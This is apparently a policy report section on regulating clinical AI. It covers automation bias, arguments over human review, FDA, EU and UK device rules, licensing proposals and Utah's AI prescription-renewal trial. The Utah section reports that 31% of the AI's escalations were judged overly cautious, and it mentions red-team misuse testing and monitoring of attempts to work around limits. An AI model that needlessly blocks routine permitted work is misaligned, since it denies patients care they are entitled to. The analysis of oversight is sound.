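*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion when one should question it. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Lahore with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult accurate AI advice averaged 84.9% on a diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 73.3% for those who received errors in three of their six cases. In an American study of 457 clinicians, accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model.

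Those experiments tested people who received a wrong suggestion. A system that passes a case to a physician can avoid the problem by withholding its best guess until the physician has written down a diagnosis, but the physician then loses the benefit of good guesses.

Doctors' skill is harder to protect. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), researchers have already documented a loss of skill among endoscopists who worked with AI-assisted colonoscopy. Passing only unfamiliar cases to doctors could make this worse, because the software then handles the routine cases that teach them what normal looks like.

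### Whether required review makes care worse

In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal JAMA that human review may soon harm patients. According to Medical Economics, they argue that AI already matches or beats physicians at tasks such as diagnosis and choosing treatments. When AI alone does better than people alone, adding a person tends to make the AI's results worse. They therefore expect AI to be ready to work alone on some, perhaps many, medical tasks by 2030.

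Their main evidence for the second step, passing the case to a person, is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. When people outperformed AI, the two together did better than people alone, but when AI outperformed people, the two together did worse than AI alone. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that physicians with AI did not outperform AI alone.

The American Medical Association (AMA) takes the opposite position, and in June 2026 adopted a policy that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. Its framework, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), makes physicians responsible for weighing competing risks and each patient's circumstances, and calls for them to preserve the independent expertise that oversight requires. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, questioned whether performing a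 diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*. The framework gives no data on whether patients do better when a physician reviews the AI's work.

Part of the disagreement is about accountability. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) describes an argument by two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, that clinicians must be responsible for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes. That is a reason to make someone answerable for the outcome, but it doesn't settle whether that person should check every prescription.

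Emanuel and his co-authors concede that most of their evidence on accuracy comes from simulated cases. Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, reports that the cardiologist Eric Topol called their conclusion unproven for that reason. Two of the co-authors also have a financial stake, since Neal Khosla runs an online clinic, Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. More importantly for unfamiliar cases, a few recent studies found that physicians did as well as AI or better, including on patients with atypical features.

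Robert Wachter, a physician who accepts much of the argument, objected that patients don't know which facts to mention. He cited the randomised trial, described earlier, in which chatbots did far worse with members of the public than when given complete descriptions. Emanuel and his co-author Abe Baker-Butler reply in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (in Wachter, 2026) that the participants were passing on somebody else's symptoms, which real patients would not do. They prefer a study by Zeltzer of 461 real online visits, in which an AI questioned the patients. The AI's treatment recommendations were better than those of the physicians, who had access to the AI's recommendations.

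That study supports handover more than full autonomy. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, critiquing what appears to be the same study, points out that the complaints were among the simplest in medicine and that the AI's confidence was too low to make a recommendation in 21% of cases. The comparison therefore covers only cases in which the AI made a recommendation. The experts who judged the recommendations were also not blinded.

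A little algebra shows when review helps. Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and o the share of its right answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review reduces errors only if

c × e > o × (1 − e)

A reviewer who corrects half of an AI's errors but overturns 1% of its right answers helps only if the AI is wrong more than about 2% of the time. Emanuel argues that better AI will be wrong less often than that.

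But error rates differ between cases. An AI that is wrong in 0.5% of familiar cases and 30% of unfamiliar ones would make 109 errors in 10,000 cases if 200 of them were unfamiliar. Having the same reviewer check every case would raise the total to about 153, while having them check only the unfamiliar cases would lower it to about 80. So even if Emanuel and his co-authors are right about reviewing everything, sending unfamiliar cases to a physician could still prevent harm to patients. This assumes that the software can identify those cases and that the physician corrects half the errors in them, which is optimistic if the physician hasn't heard of the new discovery either.

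### What a certifier can test

Much of the handover claim can be tested in ordinary ways. Programmers can check fixed rules by reading the code. A hospital can measure coverage and selective risk on its own labelled cases, as long as its patients and equipment stay much the same. Examiners can send prepared cases through the service, including on a Friday evening, and time how long a qualified person takes to act. They can also plant errors in the reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer catches.

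Examiners can also check whether the system stops when a fact is missing. The test in *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) lets the system answer, ask a clarifying question, abstain or escalate. The test specifies in advance which of these actions are acceptable in each case, so neither a human nor an AI needs to mark the replies. The same format would suit the tests proposed earlier on new drug warnings and statutes.

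Testing still leaves open whether the system will stop for kinds of unfamiliar case that nobody has thought to test. Deciding to stop is itself a prediction, with "pass this on" as the right answer, so applying test results to untested kinds of case relies on the same unverified assumption as it does for a diagnosis. A certifier could truthfully state how often a system escalated several listed kinds of case and how quickly a person responded, but that evidence would not support a general claim that the system stops when it should. For the apixaban patient, looking up current drug warnings before every renewal would be safer than relying on the model's confidence.

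## What medical device rules and technical standards require

Whether a maker has to build in such a check depends largely on medical device law. Under that law, a product is assessed against its *intended use*, the maker's own statement of what it does, for which patients, and who will use it. Different sets of rules require the maker to show different things about unfamiliar cases.

### Intended use and the American routes to market

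In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina. It was the first AI device to give a screening result without a clinician also reading the image. Its intended use was limited to adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with retinopathy, and to photographs from one model of camera. The supporting trial, published the same year by Michael Abràmoff and colleagues, enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The software had to detect the disease in more than 85% of the patients who had it and correctly rule it out in more than 82.5% of those who did not. It achieved 87% and 91%.

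These thresholds applied to one product and measured averages, which can hide failures on a small group of unfamiliar patients.

IDx-DR took the *De Novo* route, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The FDA creates a class for the device and sets conditions that later makers of similar products must meet. Most AI devices take a quicker route, *510(k) clearance*, in which the maker shows that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. This means that it has the same intended use and that any technical differences don't make it less safe or effective. The riskiest devices need *premarket approval*, which requires reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical trials.

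None of these routes includes a general test on unfamiliar cases. The 510(k) comparison is the weakest here, because a new device can match an old one that nobody tested on such cases either. FDA reviewers can still ask for more. According to a summary by the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, the agency's draft guidance on AI devices covers performance in patient subgroups and monitoring after sale. Another FDA document, on radiological imaging, lists things that can distort a measurement, such as implants, patient movement, different X-ray doses and different software versions. A maker could turn that list into tests for a lung-scan classifier, and the results would support a bounded-shift claim. Nobody has an equivalent list of the ways medical knowledge may change.

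### The evidence behind devices on sale

In *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (2024), Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues examined 521 FDA device authorisations and found no published validation on patient data for 226 of them (43%). Only 22 had been tested in a randomised trial. The FDA may have seen confidential data that the researchers could not, but a hospital deciding whether its patients resemble those tested can't see that data either.

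Daniel Windecker and colleagues examined 903 devices in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, published in 2025. The public summaries for 505 of them reported a study of clinical performance. Only 145 of those summaries gave results by sex, and 117 by age group. A purchaser therefore usually cannot tell from the summary whether a device works for patients over 80, even though age is one of the easiest differences to measure.

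Recalls give some idea of what goes wrong after authorisation. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, also from 2025, links 60 of 950 devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices without reported clinical validation accounted for a large share of them. This is a reason to want better evidence before sale, but it doesn't show that unfamiliar cases caused the failures. A recall can be a routine software fix. Recalls also happen only after somebody notices a fault, so a device that fails unnoticed on one rare group of patients may never be counted.

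### Changes approved in advance

A maker that learns of a weakness in its model may want to retrain it, but a significant change to a device normally requires a new application. In 2019 the FDA proposed an alternative, the *predetermined change control plan*, in which the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what results it will accept. If the FDA approves the plan with the device, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

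The Johner Institute gives the example of accepting images from another manufacturer's CT scanner, which is unfamiliar at first. Under a plan, the maker might collect 500 scans from it, retrain the model, and release the new version only if it misses no more tumours than the old version did on the old scanner. Until then, the new scanner stays outside the approved scope. In June 2026 the agency created a device class for radiology software that comes with such a plan, and later makers can cite that class in their own applications.

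This is the part of American device law that deals most directly with cases unlike the original data. It works for differences the maker can name beforehand. The 2019 proposal allowed for changes to the intended use, such as a new group of patients, but under later guidance, the intended use should stay the same.

A plan for the prescription system could perhaps set out a procedure for adding new drug interactions, since it could not name in advance the supplement that turns out to be dangerous with apixaban. For example, the maker could add every interaction from a stated drug-safety bulletin within two days and then rerun a fixed set of test cases. The FDA's guidance favours specific changes that a maker can verify, so it is uncertain whether the agency would accept a change defined this broadly.

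### Software that escapes device review

Under a 2016 law, decision-support software is not a device, and so does not go through the FDA, if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must also work from ordinary medical information, support a health professional's decision, and let that professional review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software. The FDA used to treat software that gave a single recommendation as a device. In revised guidance from January 2026, it stated that it does not intend to enforce device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met.

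The fourth condition relies on the professional as the safeguard, which is reasonable for familiar cases. But for the patient on apixaban, the software might show last year's guideline as its basis for renewing the drug, and a physician who hadn't heard of the discovery would be satisfied. A system that deals directly with patients, as Utah's does, can't use this exemption.

American device law has no separate category for generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. Whether a chatbot is a device depends mostly on what its maker intends it for. The FDA consulted its digital health advisers about generative AI in November 2024, and in 2026 the AMA called for oversight of these systems in proportion to their risk. Bressman and colleagues argue that the systems are difficult to regulate as devices because their uses are so broad. This breadth is one reason some scholars would license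 them as practitioners instead.

Another federal office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), partly filled the gap for predictive tools in hospital record systems. ONC certifies record software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, developers of certified software have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, such as a sepsis warning. Mondaq's *ONC Steps Into AI Regulation by Imposing Requirements* notes that the facts fall into nine categories, including measures of performance and a schedule for continued validation.

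In October 2026 the office withdrew that duty and a duty to manage the tools' risks. The rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), presents the change as relief from needless burdens. The rule takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's audit office. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists the reasons for the change: clinicians rarely opened the disclosures, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for a federal rule against discrimination.

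Most public comments opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the main readers had always been the hospital committees that buy and monitor software, not clinicians at the bedside. That seems right, and it matters for unfamiliar cases. The disclosures did not require a tool to perform well, but they showed a hospital which patients the tool had been trained on and what its known limits were, so the hospital could judge how different its own patients were. Hospitals can still demand this information in a contract, though small hospitals may have little power to insist. Nonalgorithmic adds that many of these tools fall outside FDA review, which leaves the discrimination rule as the only federal requirement for them.

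Records from a Medicare trial of AI in six states show why somebody should keep checking a tool once it is in use. The software helps decide whether Medicare will pay for a treatment. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved 22 of every 38, which raised the total share approved to 84%. This isn't an error rate, since the AI may have been right to leave doubtful requests to a person. Outsiders can ask whether it was right only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, sued for the records.

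### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also begins with a precise statement of purpose. The maker of any device above the lowest risk class, which includes most diagnostic software, must satisfy a *notified body*, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. According to the Johner Institute, the main duties are that software must be repeatable and reliable and perform as its intended use requires, and that the maker of a diagnostic device must prove how many sick patients it detects and how many healthy ones it clears. The regulation sets no minimum for either figure and requires no test on unfamiliar inputs.

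It is stricter than the 510(k) route in requiring a maker who relies on clinical evidence from another product to show that the two are technically equivalent, down to the algorithms. Even this gives limited assurance about unfamiliar cases, because near-identical models can perform differently on them, as D'Amour and colleagues' retinal models did.

The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include any AI medical device that a notified body must assess. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout the system's life. Makers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in its surroundings. Article 9 requires makers to test the system against measures and thresholds set beforehand to suit its intended purpose.

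The Act therefore requires a threshold but leaves the maker to choose it, subject to a notified body's assessment. The resilience duty plausibly covers a mistyped dose or a blurred scan, but less plausibly a medical discovery, which is neither an error nor a fault. Article 13 may be more useful because it requires the instructions to mention known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy. A maker can foresee that researchers will discover some new interaction each year, even though nobody could have foreseen the discovery about apixaban. A notified body could reasonably ask the maker to state how long its system takes to include a new interaction.

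The high-risk duties do not yet bind makers of medical devices. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, delayed them by a year, to 2 August 2028. The Medical Device Regulation still applies.

The technical detail is also unfinished. European standards bodies are writing standards for the Act. Once a standard appears in the EU's Official Journal, a maker who follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding duty. According to the Johner Institute, only one has appeared there, in October 2026, and it covers the maker's quality management. The standard on accuracy is still a working draft, and the one on robustness is a draft out for comment. These drafts may end up relying on two international standards for testing neural networks, one based on formal proof and the other on statistics. Like Levy and Perl's proposal, both methods are limited because somebody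 has to specify the disturbance first.

### Britain's AI Airlock

British device law is based on older EU directives and likewise judges a product by its intended purpose. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has been using trials to learn what it should require of AI. Its AI Airlock, opened in 2024, is a *regulatory sandbox*, a time-limited arrangement that lets companies test a product under supervision and, in some sandboxes, under relaxed rules.

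The first round took five products. One drafts the summary at the end of a radiologist's report, and another uses a language model to answer clinicians' questions from national guidelines. A third, from the company Newton's Tree, monitors other AI systems installed in hospitals for signs of declining performance. A second round of seven products followed in 2025 and included software that takes notes during consultations.

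Companies and officials use the Airlock to find out which evidence would be convincing, for instance on how often a model's output includes invented facts. Taking part doesn't count as approval, and a company must still meet the ordinary rules before it sells the product. The trials can improve the questions the MHRA asks, but they don't oblige manufacturers to answer them.

### The regulators' forum draft

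The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) brings together agencies including the FDA, the European Commission and the MHRA. Its draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (7 April 2026) covers an AI device from planning to withdrawal. The draft is explicitly neither regulation nor guidance, so it has no legal force, and it mostly describes what makers can "consider".

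It is nevertheless unusually explicit about unfamiliar cases. Its list of risks includes inputs from outside the training distribution, data that drift over time, and use in a setting other than the one where the maker validated the device. It also includes discrepancies between a model's training or reference data and current medical standards, as in the apixaban problem.

The draft then describes how a maker could act on these risks at each stage. During planning, the maker chooses its own measures and acceptance thresholds, and should ask whether it needs a learned model or could use fixed rules instead. The data should represent everything the model is meant to encounter, including different patients, equipment and sites. If that isn't achievable, the maker should tell users and consider extra local validation. Artificial data can help with rare diseases, but IMDRF warns that it may be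 a poor substitute for data from real patients.

Before release, the maker tests the model on separate data. The maker can also use stress tests, deliberate attacks and odd inputs to find where the model fails, and then tell users about those limits. These extra tests are the closest that any of these documents comes to a test for unfamiliar inputs, but they are optional and have no list of inputs to try and no pass mark.

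For the period after release, the draft suggests installing the device at a few sites first, comparing its performance between them, and deciding how far performance can fall before someone investigates. If clinicians often override a device that appears to be working normally, the maker should find out why. The maker has the legal duty to monitor, but often only the hospital has the data, so someone has to decide who does what.

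The draft's suggestions are optional, but a maker who followed all of them would have good evidence for an oversight claim and some evidence for a bounded-shift claim.

### Three standards

*ISO 14971* is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The maker identifies hazards, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. It then reduces the risks, judges what remains and keeps watching after sale. The likelihood of harm is often split into two parts:

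P(harm) = P₁ × P₂

P₁ is the chance that a dangerous situation arises, and P₂ is the chance that it then leads to harm. If one renewal in 10,000 involves an interaction so new that the system doesn't yet include it, and one in 50 of those causes serious bleeding, the risk is one in 500,000 renewals. At 10,000 renewals a month, that is about one patient every 50 months. The maker could estimate P₁ from how many interactions researchers reported in past years and how long its updates took.

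When a maker can't estimate the probability that a known hazard will cause harm, the standard still requires it to list the possible consequences and take them into account. But this helps only with hazards that somebody has thought of, and the maker decides how much risk is acceptable. A companion document, ISO/TS 24971-2, covers machine learning. The Johner Institute recommends it as a checklist but finds its concepts inconsistent.

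*IEC 62304* governs how makers develop and maintain medical software. It sorts software into classes A, B and C according to the worst harm a failure could cause. When classifying software, the maker has to assume that it will fail, so a low error rate in tests can't justify a less strict class. If a wrong prescription renewal could kill a patient, the software belongs in class C unless something outside the software, such as a pharmacist's check, reduces the risk.

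Class C requires the most detailed records of design and testing. Those records suit code that programmers wrote line by line. For a learned model, they can show which data and version the maker used, but not what the model will do with a new patient. The standard also has a category called *software of unknown provenance* for outside components that were not developed for medical use or that lack adequate development records. IMDRF recommends applying the same precautions to general-purpose language models.

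The British standard *BS 30440*, published in 2023, deals more specifically with healthcare AI. It sets out how to validate a product, from the first idea through development and testing to installation and monitoring, in a form that an outside auditor can check. Its intended readers include hospitals and health insurers as well as makers, so a purchaser could make compliance a condition of sale. It doesn't set one accuracy figure for every product, which would make little sense for tools as different as a cancer detector and an appointment scheduler. Passing an audit would show that a maker had validated its product properly for a stated use, but the evidence would still come from cases the maker had chosen.

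| Rules or standard | Performance threshold | Test for unfamiliar inputs | Documented process |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA clearance or approval | No general one; sometimes set for a product, as with IDx-DR | No general one | Yes |
| FDA change control plan | Maker's own, approved by the FDA | Only for changes named in the plan | Yes |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | None fixed in advance | None | Yes |
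| EU AI Act, for medical devices from August 2028 | "Appropriate" accuracy; maker fixes the figures | Resilience to errors and faults, with no set test | Yes |
| MHRA AI Airlock | None; a trial of methods | Under study for some products | No general duty |
| IMDRF draft | Maker's own | Suggested stress tests | Suggested |
| ISO 14971 | Maker's own limit on acceptable risk | None | Yes |
| IEC 62304 | None | None | Yes |
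| BS 30440 | No single figure | No universal test | Yes, open to audit |

### Whether a narrow intended use avoids the problem

A defender of device law may object to the criterion used in this table, arguing that approval covers only the intended use, so regulators never vouch for unusual cases and don't need to test them. This is a good argument for some products. IDx-DR, for example, accepts photographs of the retina from a particular camera and returns no result if they are too poor to read, so a clinic is very unlikely to use it by accident for another purpose, such as diagnosing pneumonia.

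The answer works less well for unfamiliar cases that fall within the intended use, such as the apixaban patient's renewal. The maker could add "except where new findings make the drug unsafe" to the intended use, but neither the patient nor the software could apply that exception without looking up the findings, and software that looks them up needs the exception less.

General-purpose models raise a different problem because a company can sell one without claiming any medical purpose. When OpenAI introduced a health section in ChatGPT in January 2026, it described the service as not intended for diagnosis or treatment. A narrow intended use keeps a product outside the device regulator's oversight, even though people still ask chatbots about their symptoms.

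A device maker may also build its product on another developer's general model. The maker's statement of intended use limits what the product is for but does not change what the model learned. IMDRF notes that such models have typically not been trained on data that represent the device's patients, and that a device can perform worse after the supplier changes the model.

American law generally lets doctors use a lawfully obtained device in ways the FDA never reviewed, because the agency doesn't regulate the practice of medicine. In Europe, a hospital that gives an AI system a new, high-risk purpose can take on the maker's legal duties under the AI Act. That rule determines who is responsible for the new use, but it doesn't provide evidence that the system is fit for it.

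Makers can prevent some of this misuse. For generative systems, IMDRF suggests that they log users' requests, look for attempts to work around the limits, and send risky requests to a person. Ordinary code can prevent more misuse when the limit is simple. For example, the prescription system can refuse any drug that isn't on Utah's list, whatever the patient types. It has no such simple way to enforce a limit that depends on what the patient means, as when someone renewing a blood-pressure tablet writes in the side-effects box that their chest started feeling tight this morning.

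## Proposals and trials that license medical AI as a practitioner

Patients expect a doctor who sees chest tightness mentioned on a prescription renewal form to put off the renewal and ask about it. Device law has no comparable rule for software. Some American scholars and policy groups therefore want to license medical AI much as states license clinicians, and Utah already lets AI systems do part of a clinician's work.

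### A licence modelled on medical training

Bressman and colleagues compare today's worries about AI, such as invented facts and declining performance, with those of the late nineteenth century, when Americans faced quack remedies and doctors of very uneven training. States responded by licensing doctors. Penn LDI sets out the equivalent steps that Bressman and colleagues propose for AI:

1. The developer shows that the system is competent at stated tasks, in a kind of national board examination for AI.
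2. The system works under supervision in an accredited health system, as a new doctor does in a residency.
3. A licence lists the functions the system may perform, for which patients and with how much independence.
4. Each hospital decides which of those functions to allow on its own premises, tracks the results and can switch the system off.
5. Every year, the developer reruns updated tests and reports how the system has performed with patients.
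6. A digital licensing board hears complaints. It can put a system on probation, require changes, or suspend or revoke the licence, and it keeps a public database of disciplined models.

Ideally, a new federal board would run the scheme. Existing bodies could also share the work, with the FDA assessing systems before release and state medical boards handling discipline. For high-risk functions, the supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for mistakes. The developer would become liable as the system gained independence, which would happen first in low-risk work.

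The annual retest deals most directly with new medical knowledge, because examiners can add questions about recent discoveries. But it is too slow to protect the patient on apixaban. If discoveries are spread evenly through the year, the next retest comes an average of six months after each one. A complaint to the board might expose the problem sooner, but only after a patient has bled and a doctor has linked the bleeding to the supplement.

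The residency lets physicians see how the system handles cases that no examiner thought of, but these cases turn up only at their natural rate. If 2% of patients are unlike those the system was trained on, a residency of 5,000 patients includes about 100 of them. Even if the system handles all 100 correctly, its failure rate on such patients could plausibly be 3%. Local credentialing is meant to catch differences between hospitals, and it suits that purpose better. The updated Epic sepsis model needed very different alarm thresholds in Michigan and Georgia, and a hospital committee could discover that before staff relied on the alarms.

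Retraining a licensed model creates another difficulty. Suppose the board orders the developer to retrain a model that keeps renewing apixaban for patients who take the supplement. Patients would wait months for the correction if the new version had to repeat the residency, but without a residency they would get a version nobody has supervised. Two models with the same design and data can still differ on unfamiliar cases. Adding the interaction to a list that ordinary code enforces avoids this choice, but some mistakes can't be fixed that way.

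McCoy, an expert quoted in Medscape (2026), raises the further doubt that these models have a "fragile frontier" and can excel at one test but fail badly at another. This is a good reason not to rely on the entry examination, but a weaker objection to supervised practice. McCoy expects safeguards to develop piecemeal rather than as a single scheme.

### Median scores and a federal office

In April 2026, Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a similar licence in JAMA. The licence would cover AI that makes decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case, according to the extract in IOMC's *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026). Bergman argues that tools that only help existing doctors can't make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of doctors.

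He explained the scheme to Penn LDI using the example of a rural health centre that has lost most or all of its physicians. The AI would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the USMLE and on any relevant specialty exam. It would then treat a set number of patients at the centre while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well enough, it would receive a one- or two-year licence for defined tasks in that setting. For example, it might be allowed to take histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe alone.

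Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the Department of Health and Human Services to run this system. Developers' fees would fund the office, and its certification would bind the states. States would still control matters such as supervision and enforcement.

The examination would probably exclude few of the strongest models, even though a median score is a stricter standard than a pass. The best models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested already outscored human experts on questions drawn from the same exam. Restricting the licence to one setting is more useful. Bergman criticises a recent White House order for encouraging review of the underlying model, because the risk to patients depends on how a clinic uses the model. He also wants every health system to measure results on its own patients.

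For unfamiliar cases, the scheme relies mostly on the system handing over to a person, which it does if a case falls outside the licensed scope or looks serious. If the licence covered renewals, a renewal of apixaban for a patient who feels well would meet neither criterion. The patient with heart failure, gout and kidney disease might look serious enough to hand over, provided the system had asked about all three.

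Someone must also be available to take the case, which is hardest to arrange in a clinic without doctors. A physician elsewhere could take it, but the licence would then need to state how quickly they must respond.

### Licensing a company or a function

The Cicero Institute, a policy group that Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale set up, has written a much more permissive scheme, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), as a model bill for state legislators to copy. Earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). ALEC, a group that circulates model bills, also has the text on its website as a draft titled *Clinical AI Services Act*.

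The bill would license a company as a new kind of healthcare provider. At the highest level of autonomy, its AI could diagnose and prescribe without a clinician reviewing individual cases. A new company would normally hold a provisional licence for two years, and would then get a full one if the state found that its AI performed at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider in the same specialty.

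The state would have 30 days to check that an application was complete and another 90 to decide, or 120 if an ethics board had to review it. If the state missed the deadline, the company would automatically receive a provisional licence once one of its officials swore that it met the minimum requirements for safety, insurance and reporting. That licence would last for 90 days or until the state decided, whichever came first.

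The Cicero Institute argues that long waits for care already harm patients, so a regulator who delays also harms them. This is a fair objection to indefinite delay. But a licence granted automatically when the regulator misses its deadline would be legal permission without certification, because nobody outside the company would have judged the evidence. Officials may cap the number of patients or require physician review during the provisional period, but an office that missed its deadline may not have set those limits either.

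One clause limits the licensed scope to acts consistent with the model's validated specifications, training data and intended use. Read literally, it forbids the company to treat many unfamiliar patients, which is a stricter limit than any in a doctor's licence. However, applying the limit requires somebody to recognise that a patient doesn't fit the training data, and the record of the patient on apixaban fits it very well.

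Another clause would let patients with several chronic conditions use the service despite any cap on numbers or restriction to certain places, if they consented and a physician attested to their condition. These patients may well need care most, but testers are also least likely to have covered their combinations of illnesses.

The bill presumes AI services are lawful unless someone identifies "a specific, data-backed safety risk". A general rule restricting them would need six votes on a nine-member advisory board. Rare failures produce little data, so regulators would struggle to write such a rule before several patients were harmed. They could still suspend an individual company's licence. Companies would have to report adverse events, which the bill defines to include a failure to escalate.

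On 13 October 2026, the AMA published a competing framework for AI agents that take on clinical functions. *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the framework sets out four questions, including what an agent may do, in which situations, and who is accountable. Nonalgorithmic quotes its principle that clinical authority "should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". A footnote defines the framework's use of "licensure" as authorisation to work in a defined clinical capacity, "not licensure to practice medicine". The AMA had already answered "Not AI" in *Who can be licensed as a physician?*

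A function's scope is easier to state than a practitioner's. "Renews the drugs on this list" is far narrower than "practises medicine". Unfamiliar cases still arise within the narrower scope, even in an ordinary task such as renewing apixaban. The two schemes differ more in who answers for mistakes. Under the AMA's liability brief of 29 October, developers answer for what they build, health systems for how they use it, and physicians for the judgement they can meaningfully exercise. The Cicero bill places the duty of care on the licensed company but caps some damages during the provisional period. The company's medical director would not be liable for the AI's outputs merely by holding that post. *Nonalgorithmic* objects that a state can fine a company but can't ask it to explain a choice as it can ask a physician.

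State medical boards cooperate through the Federation of State Medical Boards. Slides from the State of Utah summarise the Federation's work on AI as governance, accountability, physician oversight and guidance for boards. The Federation's 2024 recommendations hold physicians responsible for care they give with AI's help. Some doctors fear that the Federation will go on to enable independent licences for AI, and a resolution proposed to the AMA (2026) asks the association to draft legislation to prevent this.

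The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill proposed in Congress, would let an AI system count as a practitioner who may prescribe drugs, if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. The FDA's decision would be weak evidence that the system can handle unfamiliar cases, because none of the agency's review routes includes a general test on them. In October 2026, Senator Bill Cassidy published a draft bill under which Medicare would test paying for AI that performs a clinical function on its own, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026).

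### The Utah renewal trial

Utah started its trial before legislators had settled any of this. Doctronic charges patients $4 for a renewal, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Besides controlled substances, the drug list excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to a memo from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026). Doctors and pharmacists advising the state had several other drugs removed before the launch.

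Published accounts of the review phases differ. Under the agreement, the first phase covers 250 patients, and physicians do not switch to checking a sample until the third phase. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) also gives the figure as 250 patients. But the law firm Dinsmore describes the first phase as 250 renewals in each class of drug, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians start checking a 10% sample in the second phase.

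The difference matters for less common drugs. If the count were by class, physicians would check 250 renewals of blood thinners before any went out unreviewed. Under the agreement, 250 patients are spread over 192 entries, or about 1.3 patients per entry. Most of these patients probably take common drugs for blood pressure or cholesterol, so the first phase could end without any renewals of the blood thinner apixaban.

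### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months, all from the first phase. The table converts the percentages that Fierce Healthcare reports into numbers per 1,000 requests.

| AI's decision | Physicians' judgement | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (72%) | First reviewer agreed (91% of these) | 655 |
| Renew | First reviewer wanted more information, but a second found renewal appropriate | 43 |
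| Renew | Neither reviewer found renewal appropriate | 22 |
| Escalate (28%) | Reviewer agreed (69% of these) | 193 |
| Escalate | Reviewer judged it overly cautious (31% of these) | 87 |

Together, the first two rows show that 97% of recommended renewals were found appropriate by at least one physician. This method biases the figure upward, because the second physician reviewed only cases where the first had hesitated, and so could add approvals but not remove any. A fairer design would also send some approved renewals to a second physician.

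The reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic, which has a commercial interest in good results, and the sample was small. If they saw the AI's recommendation before forming their own opinion, automation bias may have raised the agreement further. In March, Stanford Law School criticised the trial for having no plans to evaluate it independently or publish the company's findings. The state has since published these results and begun an independent review.

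The AI and both physicians can also agree and be wrong. If all three had only last year's knowledge, they would approve the apixaban renewal, and the case would count as a success.

One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests in response to overly cautious escalations. This would save physicians' time, since 87 of every 1,000 requests were referred unnecessarily. But a reviewer may call a referral overly cautious because the case seems routine, and the apixaban case would have seemed routine to nearly everyone. Before loosening the limits, the company could rerun the 193 justified escalations and count how many the new version would approve.

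The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that nobody had notified the office of a serious incident in roughly the first three months. Doctronic rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as none to "minor-to-moderate". An outside security team tried to misuse the system and found potential weaknesses. The office judged that existing safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely and that firm blocks prevent unauthorised supply of controlled drugs. The office didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits and plans to measure most of them in later phases.

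### The medical board's objection and the state's reply

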